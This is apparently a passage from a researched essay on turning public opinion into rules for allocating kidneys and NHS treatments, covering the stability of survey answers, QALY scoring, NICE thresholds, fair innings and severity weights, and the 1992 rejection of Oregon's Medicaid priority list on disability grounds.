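| Boerstler and colleagues, first study | 19 | Up to 10 | About 1% in easy cases, 5–10% in hard ones |
| Boerstler and colleagues, second study | 52 | Up to 10 | About 1% in easy cases, 12–14% in hard ones |
| *Moral Change or Noise?* | 404 | 3 to 5 | 6–20%, depending on the case |

The larger study also found that people changed in different ways. Those whose answers were steadiest tended to rely more and more on the feature they cared about most. Others considered many features throughout, and the least consistent group kept changing how much weight they gave each one. Models trained on a person's own answers made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the least consistent group than for the most consistent. Predictions for the least consistent group also tended to get worse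 over time.

Choices alone don't show why someone changed their answer. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans while they worked through three kidney cases. Four changed an opinion they had expressed earlier in the interview, usually while explaining it. One said that a patient's future working hours should not matter, but later used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their decisions, and some of them said that more information might change their minds.

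The interviews also showed that a fixed weight for each feature can be a poor description of someone's reasoning. Half the participants used thresholds or something similar. One thought it mattered whether a patient had dependants but not whether there were one or two, since losing a parent was terrible in either case. Others counted waiting time only once it reached around five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Many said that weighing features best described what they did, but could not say what the weights were.

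### Noise, learning or no settled view

If the reversals are random slips, a large survey can still identify which patient most people prefer. Suppose 60% of the public prefer Patient A and everyone answers against their own preference 14% of the time. The survey will then show 57% for Patient A (0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14). Patient A still wins, but a weight based on the odds falls from 1.5 to 1.3. This does little harm to a tie-break, which depends on the order, but it distorts any system that uses the size of the weights.

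Errors in the same direction don't cancel out. Tired people may look only at the feature they find most important, and if that is age for most of them, the survey results will overstate how much the public cares about age. Fatigue could explain why the steadier participants in the 2025 study relied on fewer features as time went on, but they may instead have been working out what they really thought. A designer should trust their early answers if they were getting tired, but their later ones if they were working out their views. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that designers can't tell which explanation is right without asking people for their reasons.

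If people are learning, a one-time survey records their first attempt. Freedman and colleagues' respondents took an average of seven minutes to make 28 decisions, or 15 seconds each. The interviews suggest that some of them might have answered differently if someone had asked them why.

In the hardest cases, people may have no settled view for a survey to find. Someone who sees little reason to favor one patient over another can pick a different one each day without having changed any opinion. This explanation fits the pattern of reversals better than general inattention, which would have made answers to the easy cases inconsistent too. It can't explain every reversal, since some interviewees changed their minds for reasons.

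This explanation is also the most awkward for anyone trying to estimate weights. Nearly everyone prefers a healthy 30-year-old to a 70-year-old with several problems, so that comparison reveals little about how people trade one feature against another. To learn how many extra years of life outweigh a dependant, researchers need cases where the two are nearly balanced. A respondent may not mind which patient gets the kidney in such a case, but the choice still matters to the patients. Boerstler and colleagues point out that people's answers are least stable in these cases.

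The top and bottom of Freedman and colleagues' ranking are therefore probably secure, but the middle is less so. Their scores imply that about two-thirds of people would choose a healthy 70-year-old who drank lightly over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had cancer in remission. Boerstler and colleagues call cases with that level of agreement controversial, and found that people often reversed their judgments about them. The simulated software nevertheless favoured the older patient in every tie between the two.

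### Recording doubt and correcting mistakes

One response is to let people decline to choose. In a pilot for *Indecision Modeling*, 62 people answered 15 kidney questions and could flip a coin instead of picking a patient. They flipped 275 times, chose the more popular patient 581 times and the other patient 74 times. A separate group of 60 people had to pick someone and chose the more popular patient 83% of the time.

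No simple adjustment makes the two surveys agree. The popular patient gets 89% of the first group's votes if coin flips are excluded, and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. Both figures differ significantly from the second group's 83%. Assuming that the two groups were otherwise alike, the people in the second group who would have flipped a coin must have chosen the popular patient about 71% of the time. Many of them evidently had a leaning but preferred not to act on it. Forcing them to choose records that leaning as a vote, and a system trained on the votes will act on it every time.

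A larger study in the same paper tested whether people flip a coin for a common reason. Of 132 people who had the option, 26 never used it. For 29 of the other 106, the best explanation was that they flipped when two patients seemed nearly equal, and for 22 it was that they flipped when both patients had strong claims. So a designer can't treat every coin flip as support for a lottery. But where most people decline to choose, a system could draw lots or favour whoever has waited longest. *Who Gets the Kidney?* reports that language models seldom take the coin-flip option, which makes them a poor substitute for asking people.

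A more ambitious proposal is to correct people's answers. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, want to predict what people would say if they were informed, rational and impartial. They take the idea from Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. They call their method "artificial improved democracy", and it deals with three kinds of error:

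- **Ignorance.** Researchers give participants different amounts of information, measure how their judgments change, and use the results to predict what better-informed people would choose.
- **Confusion.** They vary how many features each patient has, to see whether people put unusual weight on one feature only when there is too much to take in.
- **Bias.** They leave out features that participants themselves reject, such as race, gender and wealth, and check whether other details, such as a postcode, bring them back in.

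They want the program to advise doctors, not replace them. They describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. A program trained on the surgeon's own past judgments could provide a second opinion, and if its answer differed from the surgeon's, the surgeon would have a reason to reconsider.

Correcting for ignorance is the easiest part to defend, since few people would want a policy to depend on their misunderstanding of a prognosis. Deciding what counts as bias is harder. Some of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees worried that they favoured patients with dependants because they were parents themselves. Being a parent might distort their judgment or help them understand what a child would lose. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would judge such cases by people's own standards, but these interviewees were unsure what their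 standards required.

The method also assumes that an informed and impartial person would have a definite answer. That may be false in the cases where people waver most, and the program would then attribute to them a view they don't hold. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining surveys with interviews and citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses an issue before making recommendations. This is slower and more expensive, but participants correct their own views and can explain what changed their minds.

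### How American kidney policy is made

The US transplant network also asks people to compare pairs, but gives their answers much less influence. Its kidney and pancreas committees have been designing a points system, like the one for lungs, for organs from deceased donors. They began by choosing the attributes that could earn points. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Concept Paper* (Larkin and White, 2021) presented the committees' progress and invited public comments for eight weeks.

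In January 2022 the network opened an online exercise in which participants compared the attributes in pairs. According to the summary of a committee meeting that month (OPTN, 2022), the exercise was meant to help members discuss the weights. The committees then considered the results alongside written comments, according to a summer update (OPTN, 2022), and were free to depart from them.

This process reverses the order Freedman and colleagues followed, in which members of the public proposed the features before anyone compared patients. The network's participants could say how much medical urgency should count, but they couldn't add a patient's drinking or criminal record to the list of features. The law restricts the committees too. OPTN (2020) says the attributes in its points systems must comply with the National Organ Transplant Act and a federal regulation called the Final Rule.

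The difference matters because the public and the hospitals disagree about what is relevant. Most kidney exchanges consider medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and waiting time, according to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg. Many people in their team's surveys also wanted to count dependants, violent crime or behaviour that had caused the kidney disease, though opinion on dependants and crime was divided. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that the public has some right to see its values represented, partly because it pays for public hospitals. That is a good reason to let the public question the committees' list, but a survey in which people are divided over criminal records is not a mandate to use them.

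The committees can also see what a set of weights would do before they adopt it. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* explains that a joint workgroup gave the attributes preliminary values for this purpose. Simulating one year of a policy used to take more than six hours, but *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (2025) describes a program that does it in about 15 seconds. The program's developers simulated 50,000 policies, built a website where committee members could compare the results, and picked four policies that balanced the competing aims in different ways.

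Members can therefore start from the outcomes they want and work back to the weights, instead of deciding in the abstract how many points a year of waiting deserves. If a simulation shows that some weights would leave one group of patients waiting much longer than the rest, members can change those weights before anyone is harmed. A citizens' assembly could use the same tools to see how the weights it was choosing would affect patients.

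## Life years, fair innings and public opinion in British health rationing

For more than twenty years, Britain has used the public's judgments in a formula that affects who lives longer. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments are worth their price. Members of the public have determined, through interviews, how much a year in poor health counts. Ministers and NICE themselves decide how much the NHS should pay for that year and whether a child's year should count for more than a pensioner's, though NICE has often asked the public for advice.

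### Scoring a year of life

NICE measures the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health is one QALY, and a year in poorer health is a fraction of one. To find the fraction, researchers ask patients to fill in a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Patients rate each from 1 (no problems) to 5 (extreme problems). A patient with the profile 21321 has slight trouble walking, moderate trouble with usual activities and slight pain, but no other problems. *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), a press release from ISPOR, a society of health economists, explains that a table called a value set converts each of the 3,125 possible profiles into a score by deducting an amount for each problem.

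The deductions come from interviews with the public. In a time trade-off, the interviewer asks someone to choose between living for ten years in a certain state of ill health, then dying, and living a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the person can't choose. If someone finds ten years with a disability and seven years in full health equally good, the disability scores 7/10, or 0.7.

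A standard gamble uses risk instead of lost years. The person chooses between living with the disability for certain and having a treatment that will either restore full health or kill them immediately. If they find the two options equally good when the treatment has a 70% chance of success, the score is again 0.7. The two methods often produce different scores for the same condition. A cautious person may refuse any risk of immediate death but be willing to give up a few years at the end of life.

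Scores can also fall below zero, because some people would rather die than live in the worst states. For these states, interviewers using the current form of time trade-off describe a life with ten years of full health followed by ten years in the bad state. Someone who values that life the same as five years of full health scores the bad state at (5 − 10)/10, or −0.5.

Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, used time trade-offs in 1,200 interviews with a representative sample of British adults. Participants judged 102 of the profiles, and the researchers used a statistical model to score the rest. They excluded answers that participants said they would reconsider, which should remove some of the wavering seen in the kidney studies.

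Even in careful interviews, the scores depend heavily on the researchers' methods. A value set for England published in 2018 gave the worst possible health a score of −0.285, whereas the new one gives it −0.567, as Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) note in *EQ-5D population norms for England*. The two teams used different questions and models as well as different samples. NICE declined to use the 2018 set because independent reviewers had doubts about its data and modelling. Until 2026, NICE relied on scores from interviews in the early 1990s.

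These questions are all about the respondent's own life. Someone who would give up three years out of ten to be free of a disability may still think that a disabled stranger has as strong a claim to be saved as anyone else. NICE uses the answers to compare and add up health across different people, and Cheng and colleagues mention recent critics who doubt that the answers justify this.

### What the NHS pays for a QALY

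NICE compares a new treatment with existing care by dividing the extra cost by the extra QALYs. A drug that costs £12,000 more per patient and adds 0.4 QALYs costs £30,000 per QALY. For many years the standard range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), a medicine needed to cost less than £20,000 per QALY for routine use. Between the two figures, committees also considered factors such as uncertainty and innovation, and above £30,000 they regarded the medicine as poor value. NICE did not base this range on evidence of how much health the same money could produce elsewhere in the NHS.

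The government decided to raise the range to between £25,000 and £35,000 from April 2026. Regulations that the UK government (2026) laid before parliament in March give ministers a limited power to set the standard threshold, and NICE no longer has to consult on changes to its procedures that result from a minister's direction. Exceptions to the standard range include very rare diseases, for which NICE can accept £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY.

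NICE already recommends 91% of about 70 medicines or uses of medicines each year, and it expects the higher range to let it recommend three to five more. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug companies' trade body, estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). But if the money comes out of other NHS services, other patients will lose, and they will be harder to identify than the patients who receive a new drug. NICE has recommended research into which social groups bear these losses.

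Elected ministers have a stronger claim than 1,200 interviewees to decide how much the country spends on medicines. However, one stated aim of the new range is to support the life sciences industry and the wider economy, so it doesn't reflect a public judgment about what a year of life is worth.

### Ten years that count as seven

Suppose two patients will each die without an operation that costs £280,000 per patient and would give them ten more years. One would return to full health and gain 10 QALYs. The other has a permanent disability, with a quality-of-life score of 0.7, and would gain 7. The operation costs £28,000 per QALY for the first patient and £40,000 for the second, so only the first figure is within NICE's new range.

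NICE assesses treatments for groups of patients and would not compare these two people. But the same arithmetic applies to a drug that extends the lives of people with a disabling disease without curing it. Each extra year counts for less when their remaining symptoms are worse.

John Harris, the philosopher who denied that the Moral Machine had any moral value, made the best-known objection to this in 1987. He argued that patients who already have the misfortune of a disability suffer a second one when it lowers their priority for life-saving treatment. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, connects the objection to Harris's view that a life has value because the person living it wants to go on living. On that view, if two patients equally want to live, their lives are equally worth saving, even if one of them would rather not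 have a disability. In the United States, similar concerns have led lawmakers to restrict the use of QALYs.

Harris's principle implies that children with Down syndrome should have the same chance of a heart transplant as anyone else, regardless of how an outsider would score their quality of life. About half of children with Down syndrome are born with heart defects, and some need a transplant. Savulescu cites a study of major American children's transplant centres that found only 26 patients with Down syndrome on their waiting lists between 1992 and 2020. Those who were selected did about as well as other children.

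Defenders of QALYs point out that the measure often favours disabled people, because a treatment that raises someone's score from 0.4 to 0.8 gains twice as many QALYs per year as one that raises it from 0.8 to 1. This is true of treatments that improve health, but Harris's objection is about treatments that save lives.

Peter Singer and colleagues answered Harris more directly in 1995 with Rawls's test of choosing a rule without knowing who you will be. Someone who could be either patient would expect more good life from a rule that favoured the one with the better outlook. But people who already have a disability know that the rule works against them. They would also have to accept that ten years of their lives are worth less than ten of someone else's, and they may not agree. People living with a disability often rate their quality of life higher than the general public rates it for them,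 and the scores used in rationing come from the public. NICE's recommendations from a recent public dialogue include following the debate about whether patients should supply the scores instead.

Cures raise a harder objection to Harris. If ten years with the disability count as 10 QALYs, curing it adds none, and the NHS would have no reason to pay for the cure. The cure counts as a benefit only if a year with the disability scores below 1. Harris could say that the NHS should use the scores for treatments that improve life and count every year equally when deciding whose life to save. But many treatments both improve and save lives, and a committee would have to decide how to combine the two measures.

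Harris's view of equality can also require more than many of its supporters would want. Savulescu gives the example of babies with trisomy 18, which causes profound intellectual disability, complex heart defects and often death in childhood. On Harris's view, they too should have an equal chance of a scarce heart. People who reject this may do so because the babies would probably not live long, and one can count expected survival without counting quality of life. The argument about cures shows why health economists need a score for disability, but not that they should use it to decide who is worth keeping alive.

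### A fair share of life

A QALY counts the same whether a child or a pensioner gains it, despite the measure's reputation for ageism. The young do better in practice because saving a child's life usually produces more years. The health economist Alan Williams thought the standard formula should favour the young more. In 1997 he set out a version of the fair innings argument, named after a batsman's turn in cricket, which holds that everyone is entitled to a normal span of life in reasonable health. As *Balancing Equity and Efficiency in the Allocation of Health Resources* describes the view, people who get less have been cheated and people who get more are living on borrowed time.

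Williams proposed giving more weight to health gains for people who would otherwise fall short of a fair innings. He measured the innings in lifetime QALYs, so it included past health as well as age. The weights depended on how much total health society would give up to distribute health more equally.

Suppose, in a simple version, that a fair innings is 70 QALYs and a patient's weight is 70 divided by the lifetime QALYs they will have without treatment. Each patient below will die now without treatment and live ten more years with it.

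| Patient | Lifetime QALYs without treatment | Weight | QALYs gained | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35, always healthy | 35 | 2.00 | 10 | 20.0 |
| Aged 50, always healthy | 50 | 1.40 | 10 | 14.0 |
| Aged 50, disabled from birth (0.7) | 35 | 2.00 | 7 | 14.0 |
| Aged 50, disabled for one year (0.7) | 49.7 | 1.41 | 7 | 9.9 |
| Aged 80, always healthy | 80 | 0.88 | 10 | 8.8 |

The weights make the healthy 35-year-old's gain count for more than twice as much as the healthy 80-year-old's, where the two would otherwise tie. The table also contains a partial answer to Harris. The person disabled from birth gains only 7 QALYs but has had a worse life so far, and under this formula the two effects cancel exactly. But someone who became disabled a year ago gets almost no compensation and still comes well behind a healthy person of the same age.

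If health economists estimated lifetime health separately for each sex, the formula would give men extra weight, because women live longer on average. Fewer people would welcome this consequence, and the Moral Machine's visitors preferred to save women.

Harris had proposed his own version in the 1980s, and it is less sensitive to age. According to Savulescu, Harris would treat everyone equally until they had reached a fair innings, which he put at around 70, and give lower priority to people beyond it. A 20-year-old and a 60-year-old would therefore have equal claims, whereas Williams would favour the 20-year-old. Under Harris's version, however, a patient with the same claim as a teenager could have a much weaker one as soon as they passed the threshold.

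Critics call both versions ageist. Williams, who was in his late sixties or older when he defended the idea, thought his own generation should accept the sacrifice. In a passage quoted in *One and done?*, he writes that it "calls for self-restraint by us elderly". A common defence, which also applies to cars, is that everyone who is old was once young.

This defence depends on the rule having been in place for a long time. Brauer (2008), in *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels' Just health*, examines the philosopher Norman Daniels's distinction between fairness to age groups and fairness to generations. A rule can be fair to people who live under it from birth to death but unfair to those who are already 75 when it begins, because they lose priority without having benefited from it when they were young.

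Health authorities disagreed during the Covid-19 pandemic about whether age should count. *Systemising triage* reports that guidelines from the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society favoured patients who had lived through fewer stages of life, but only when patients had similar clinical priority. Pakistan's National Bioethics Committee suggested comparing five age ranges. Spain's health ministry rejected fair innings as a violation of equal human dignity, which is close to the German position on crashes. In Britain, according to Savulescu, officials believed that an age limit for ventilators would break discrimination law, so doctors used "frailty" instead. He regards frailty as a stand-in for a patient's chance of survival, length of life and quality of life. If he is right, using it brought back much of what the law was supposed to exclude and made it harder to challenge.

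### What surveys find about age

Survey respondents tend to favour the young when judging health care, as they do when judging crashes. *The application of the QALY measure in the assessment of the effects*, a review of research on older patients, finds that the public generally values health gains more when they go to younger people. *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* cites studies that used hypothetical patients to compare several principles and found that fair innings best fitted people's choices.

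These results are hard to interpret because some respondents who choose to save a 20-year-old over a 60-year-old do so simply because the younger patient has more years ahead. To isolate age, a researcher has to hold the years gained constant. Savulescu describes a survey on ventilators that did this, and people still strongly supported the younger patient when both would gain the same number of years. The same respondents would presumably give 20 more years to a 35-year-old rather than a 50-year-old, though Harris would treat the two equally and a simple count of QALYs would be the same for both.

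Savulescu notes that the preference is absent in some East Asian societies. Where people do hold it, their reasons are unclear. They may believe in a fair innings, think that younger adults have children to look after, or feel that death in old age is less sad. Priority would depend on a person's lifetime health if a policy were based on the first reason, and on their family if it were based on the second.

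### Thirty people who rejected age weights

NICE sought advice from its Citizens Council, a panel of thirty members of the public who met for several days at a time, heard from experts and discussed a moral question before reporting. In 2003 NICE asked the council whether age should affect decisions about treatment. The council concluded that NICE should not value health more highly in one age group than in another, and should not consider the social roles people have at different ages. It accepted age as a factor only where age indicated how much a treatment would help or harm someone.

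This is the opposite of what most surveys find. Discussion may have changed people's minds, but the question was also different. The council was advising on a rule for a national health service, whereas survey respondents usually choose between two imaginary patients. As in the research on driverless cars, people may favour the young in a single case and still not want an institution to make that its policy. Thirty people are too few to establish what the country would think after similar discussion, but they gave reasons that NICE could examine and publish.

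NICE included the council's position on age in *Social Value Judgements*, the statement of principles it published in 2005 and revised in 2008. In 2006 most council members also supported a limited "rule of rescue", under which the NHS would sometimes pay more than usual to save an identifiable person in immediate danger. NICE declined to adopt one, reasoning that other patients, whom nobody could name, would go without treatment as a result.

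NICE could therefore reject public advice, but it had to do so openly and explain why. But an institution that chooses which advice to follow can use a citizens' panel to support decisions it would have made anyway. Publishing both the advice and its reply reduces this risk, because outsiders can compare them.

### Extra weight for severe illness

Since 2022 NICE has departed from the rule that every QALY counts the same. If a disease is severe enough, committees multiply the QALYs gained from treating it by 1.2 or 1.7. They measure severity by how much future health patients lose under existing care, compared with people of the same age and sex who don't have the disease. The multiplier is 1.2 if patients lose at least 12 QALYs or 85% of their future QALYs, and 1.7 if they lose at least 18 QALYs or 95%. Committees give later years less weight when they calculate these losses.

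For example, suppose a ten-year-old who would have had 24 more QALYs will have only 5 because of a disease. The child loses 19 QALYs, or 79%, and the number lost is large enough for a weight of 1.7. A 70-year-old who would have had 8 QALYs but will have only 1 loses 7, or 88%, and the percentage is high enough for a weight of 1.2. If each patient's treatment costs £50,000 per QALY, the weights reduce this to about £29,400 for the child and £41,700 for the older person. NICE would consider the first price acceptable but probably not the second.

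The system never assigns a weight to age, but age still affects the result. Wailoo, Gorrod and Dunning (2026), in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, examined 555 NICE decisions from 2009 to 2024. In every case where the loss exceeded 18 QALYs, the patients' starting age was below 20. The percentage measure instead peaks at around age 60. By using both measures, NICE avoids consistently favouring the young or the old.

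NICE did not take the weights from a survey. It designed them to cost the NHS about the same overall as the rule they replaced, which gave extra weight to treatments for people near the end of life. Wailoo and colleagues found that they did, with an average weight of 1.116 before the change and 1.125 after it. In a review of the weights, NICE said there was evidence that society values treating severe disease highly, but that it needed more research on how much extra weight people wanted.

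One way to find out is a person trade-off, which asks directly about other people's health. Hayes, Radu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, used this method with 990 people. Respondents chose which of two groups of 100 patients to treat. All the patients were 45 years old and would gain the same amount of health, but one group was losing 20% of its future health and the other was losing more. After each choice, the researchers added patients to the rejected group, until the respondent had no preference between the two. Someone who has no preference between treating 100 severely ill patients and 150 mildly ill ones gives each severely ill patient 1.5 times the weight of a mildly ill one.

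| Future health lost (%) | Median weight | Mean weight | NICE's weight for the same percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.13 | 1.53 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.56 | 2.22 | 1 |
| 65 | 1.75 | 2.44 | 1 |
| 75 | 1.75 | 2.56 | 1 |
| 85 | 1.75 | 2.53 | 1.2 |
| 95 | 1.61 | 2.55 | 1.7 |

Hayes and colleagues conclude that the public would start giving extra weight at much lower severity than NICE does. In a separate task, respondents on average called a condition severe when it took away 48% of future health and very severe when it took away 64%.

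The general pattern is plausible, but the numbers depend heavily on the design. In a pilot, the researchers started with mild conditions and worked upwards, and many people reached the maximum weight of 10 when the conditions were only moderately severe. In the final version, respondents started with the most severe condition, which tended to keep their later answers lower. Hayes and colleagues say that either order would have been equally valid. They also dropped the word "QALY" after participants in early interviews confused it with an ordinary year of life.

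The gap between the two columns of weights shows how much the results depend on how the answers are aggregated. The scale runs from 0.1 for someone who always chooses the mildly ill to 10 for someone who always chooses the severely ill. Two people at opposite extremes hold exactly opposed views, but the mean of their weights is 5.05. The mean therefore exaggerates support for the severely ill whenever opinion is divided, and the researchers are right to prefer the median. Yet the median can hide strong views, because it could be the same whether a 30% minority wanted a weight of 10 or a weight of 2.

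Respondents' general opinions were almost as hard to turn into a weight. In the same survey, 60% agreed that the NHS should be willing to spend more on severely ill patients, and 65% agreed that a health system should produce as much health as possible, whoever receives it. At least a quarter must have agreed with both. Many people may want to help the worst off up to a point, but that point has to be specified as a number.

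Other studies give very different numbers. Hayes and colleagues cite a 2014 review by Nord and Johansen in which a gain for a severely ill person was worth two or three times as much, on average, as the same gain for someone less ill. The estimates ranged from less than 1 to more than 100. A Dutch study also found that people gave less weight to severity the older the patients were.

Some of the public's views could make Harris's problem worse. In British interviews from 1999, people were reluctant to give resources to patients who would still be in a severe state after treatment, even when treating them would have produced the most QALYs. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a similar reluctance may explain why the median weight fell for the most severe condition in their survey. If NICE adopted that preference, people whose disabilities can't be cured would lose more than they do under the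 ordinary formula.

The ABPI also has a financial interest in the survey it commissioned, because its members could charge more for some drugs if NICE raised the weights. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason for a public body to collect its own. After holding a public dialogue on severe disease, NICE recommended that public values, rather than the priorities of people with a financial interest, should guide future changes to the weights. It didn't plan to change the weights straight away. According to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026), the main phase of a larger survey began in January 2026 and should report by the end of 2027. NICE will consider the results alongside policy and practical constraints.

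### New scores and their unexpected losers

On 27 August 2026, NICE began using the scores from Rowen and colleagues' interviews. The new scores give more weight than the old ones to anxiety, depression and problems with usual activities, and they are higher for many states of ill health. Cheng and colleagues applied both sets of scores to 7,169 people's answers from a 2017 health survey. The average was 0.833 with the old scores and 0.891 with the new ones.

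Raising the score for a disease increases the benefit credited to treatments that prolong life with the disease, but reduces the benefit credited to treatments that relieve it. If the score rises from 0.5 to 0.7, a drug that keeps someone alive with the disease for a year is credited with 0.7 QALYs instead of 0.5. A drug that removes all its symptoms for a year is credited with 0.3 instead of 0.5. This is a smaller version of the problem about cures that Harris's critics raised. The closer the formula comes to counting a year with a disability as a full year, the less relieving the disability counts for.

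NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports how the change would have affected 39 earlier decisions. The cost per QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer medicines. It rose by a median of 59% for medicines for other conditions, such as migraine and psoriasis, that improved quality of life without extending life. The 59% figure comes from only 11 estimates, and NICE thinks modest price cuts could offset much of the effect.

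NICE also identified people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis among those who might lose out. It decided to go ahead because it considered the new scores a more accurate measure of what the public values. It promised to brief its committees on the groups at risk and on the committees' own flexibility. The ABPI looked at 71 appraisals and warned that patients might lose access to some medicines (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*).

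The interviewees said how many years of their own lives they would give up to avoid various health problems. No one asked them whether the NHS should spend more on cancer and less on migraine. NICE treats their answers as a measurement, so it has followed them even where it expects this to leave some disabled people worse off, whereas it treated the Citizens Council's views as advice it was free to disagree with. Yet the choice of scoring method can move more money between patients than the answers to many of the questions NICE put to the council.

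NICE won't reopen old decisions just to apply the new scores, so for some years the NHS will pay for some treatments based on what people said in the early 1990s and for others based on what people say now.

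## Oregon's treatment list and American disability law

NICE adopted the public's new scores although it expected some disabled people to lose out. In 1992 the US government took the opposite view of a similar problem and refused to approve a health plan from Oregon. The state wanted to rank medical treatments by priority and have Medicaid pay for as many as it could afford, starting from the top. Medicaid, which the states run with federal help, is the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes.

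### Teeth before appendixes

Oregon's legislature began the plan in 1989. Other states were saving money by removing families from Medicaid, but Oregon wanted to cover more people and fewer treatments. Everyone below the federal poverty line would have insurance, and the state would pay for treatments as far down the list as its budget allowed.

A state commission drew up the list. It gathered opinions at dozens of community meetings and surveyed about a thousand residents by telephone, asking them to score health problems from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). It then combined the scores with estimates of what each treatment cost, how much it helped and how long the benefit lasted.

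The first list, in 1990, covered about 2,000 procedures and put capping a tooth above removing an inflamed appendix. In a hypothetical example, a $40 cap improves a patient's health by 0.1 for four years, producing 0.4 QALYs at $100 each. A $5,000 operation for appendicitis saves someone who will live another 40 years in good health, producing 40 QALYs at $125 each. The cap ranks higher because its cost per QALY is lower, even though the patient with appendicitis may die without surgery. Cost per QALY measures health gained per dollar, but most people comparing these patients would ask who needs help more.

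The commission quickly dropped this list, and by 1991 it had ranked more than 700 condition-treatment pairs using a different method. The commissioners ranked broad categories of treatment, then moved individual entries by hand. They drew on values people had expressed at the meetings, but the survey scores still influenced the order.

### The refusal of 1992

Oregon needed federal permission to change its Medicaid programme. Louis Sullivan, who headed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), refused it on 3 August 1992. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces the legal analysis in which the department concluded that the list rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's. That premise was incompatible with the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which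 forbids state governments to discriminate against disabled people.

HHS objected mainly to the telephone survey, which it thought had quantified stereotypes about disability. Researchers had found that people without a disability systematically underrate the lives of people who have one. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment saw the same bias in Oregon's results, and the commission had reported that people who had experienced a problem thought it less severe than other people did.

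Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had only a limited effect. But by the state's own figures, replacing the survey's values with a constant 0.5 would move more than 120 services, or about one in six, at least 30 places on the list, and one would move 161. Since the budget determined where coverage stopped, a shift of 30 places could decide whether Medicaid paid for a treatment.

HHS also objected to the changes the commissioners had made by hand. Two of the community values behind those changes, "quality of life" and "ability to function", favoured treatments that restored patients to health and independence over those that left them with a disability. People had expressed these values at public meetings rather than in a telephone survey. Although discussion can correct misunderstandings, it may not correct an assumption that nearly all the participants share.

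For example, Medicaid would have covered liver transplants for most kinds of cirrhosis, which were at line 366, but not for cirrhosis caused by alcohol, which was at line 690. HHS saw no medical reason for the gap and treated alcoholism as a disability. It suggested that Oregon could instead follow Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, which paid for transplants for alcohol-related cirrhosis if patients had enough support to help them through rehabilitation.

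The state could still consider cost and any neutral factor that did not have a particular exclusionary effect on disabled people. HHS cited a 1985 case in which the Supreme Court allowed a state to cut its hospital coverage from 20 days to 14. But HHS rejected any method that deliberately rationed care by associating quality of life with disability. Taken literally, this would make it hard to give a treatment credit for relieving a disability, the same problem that cures pose for Harris's view.

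### What Oregon changed

The commission removed the survey scores and ranked treatments mainly by how well they prevented death or left patients free of symptoms, and then by cost. HHS approved the plan in March 1993 but, according to NASHP's *Breakthrough or Barrier?*, asked for further changes because of a Justice Department opinion from January. Oregon had to drop the symptom criterion, which could still have counted against people with lasting disabilities. CancerNetwork's *Oregon implements plan using prioritized list* reports that the state began with 745 pairs of conditions and treatments and paid for the first 606.

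Removing the public's scores avoided one source of bias, but it gave the commissioners' own judgment more influence over the ranking and Oregon's residents less. The dispute was still going on in February 2024, when Terdal, a consumer advocate, thanked a state House committee for backing a bill to ban QALYs from the list.

### People who live with a condition

The evidence for the bias HHS described is more mixed than its analysis implied. In *Patient versus general population health state valuations*, 483 people with back pain valued their own health at 0.731 on average, while the public's values for these patients' health averaged 0.632. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) reports a meta-analysis, conducted with Anne Stiggelbout, of 30 studies covering many conditions. Patients gave higher scores than other people overall, but the gap depended heavily on the method.

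| Method | Comparisons | How much higher patients scored (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off, all comparisons | 25 | 0.05 |
| Time trade-off, patients valuing their own health | 3 | 0.24 |
| Time trade-off, everyone valuing a description | 22 | 0.02 |
| Marking a point on a line | 22 | 0.04 |
| Standard gamble | 24 | 0.01 (not significant) |

The only large gap appeared when patients valued their own health, and it rests on three comparisons, which Peeters and Stiggelbout thought were too few to support practical conclusions. An earlier review, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, found no gap even for patients' own health. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected that measurement methods caused most of the differences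 other researchers had reported.

The gap may be reversed for mental health. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* cites evidence that people who have had mental health problems may give those problems lower scores than the public does. HHS was right that scores can depend on who gives them, but the public does not underrate every condition, so adding a fixed amount to all of its scores would not correct them.

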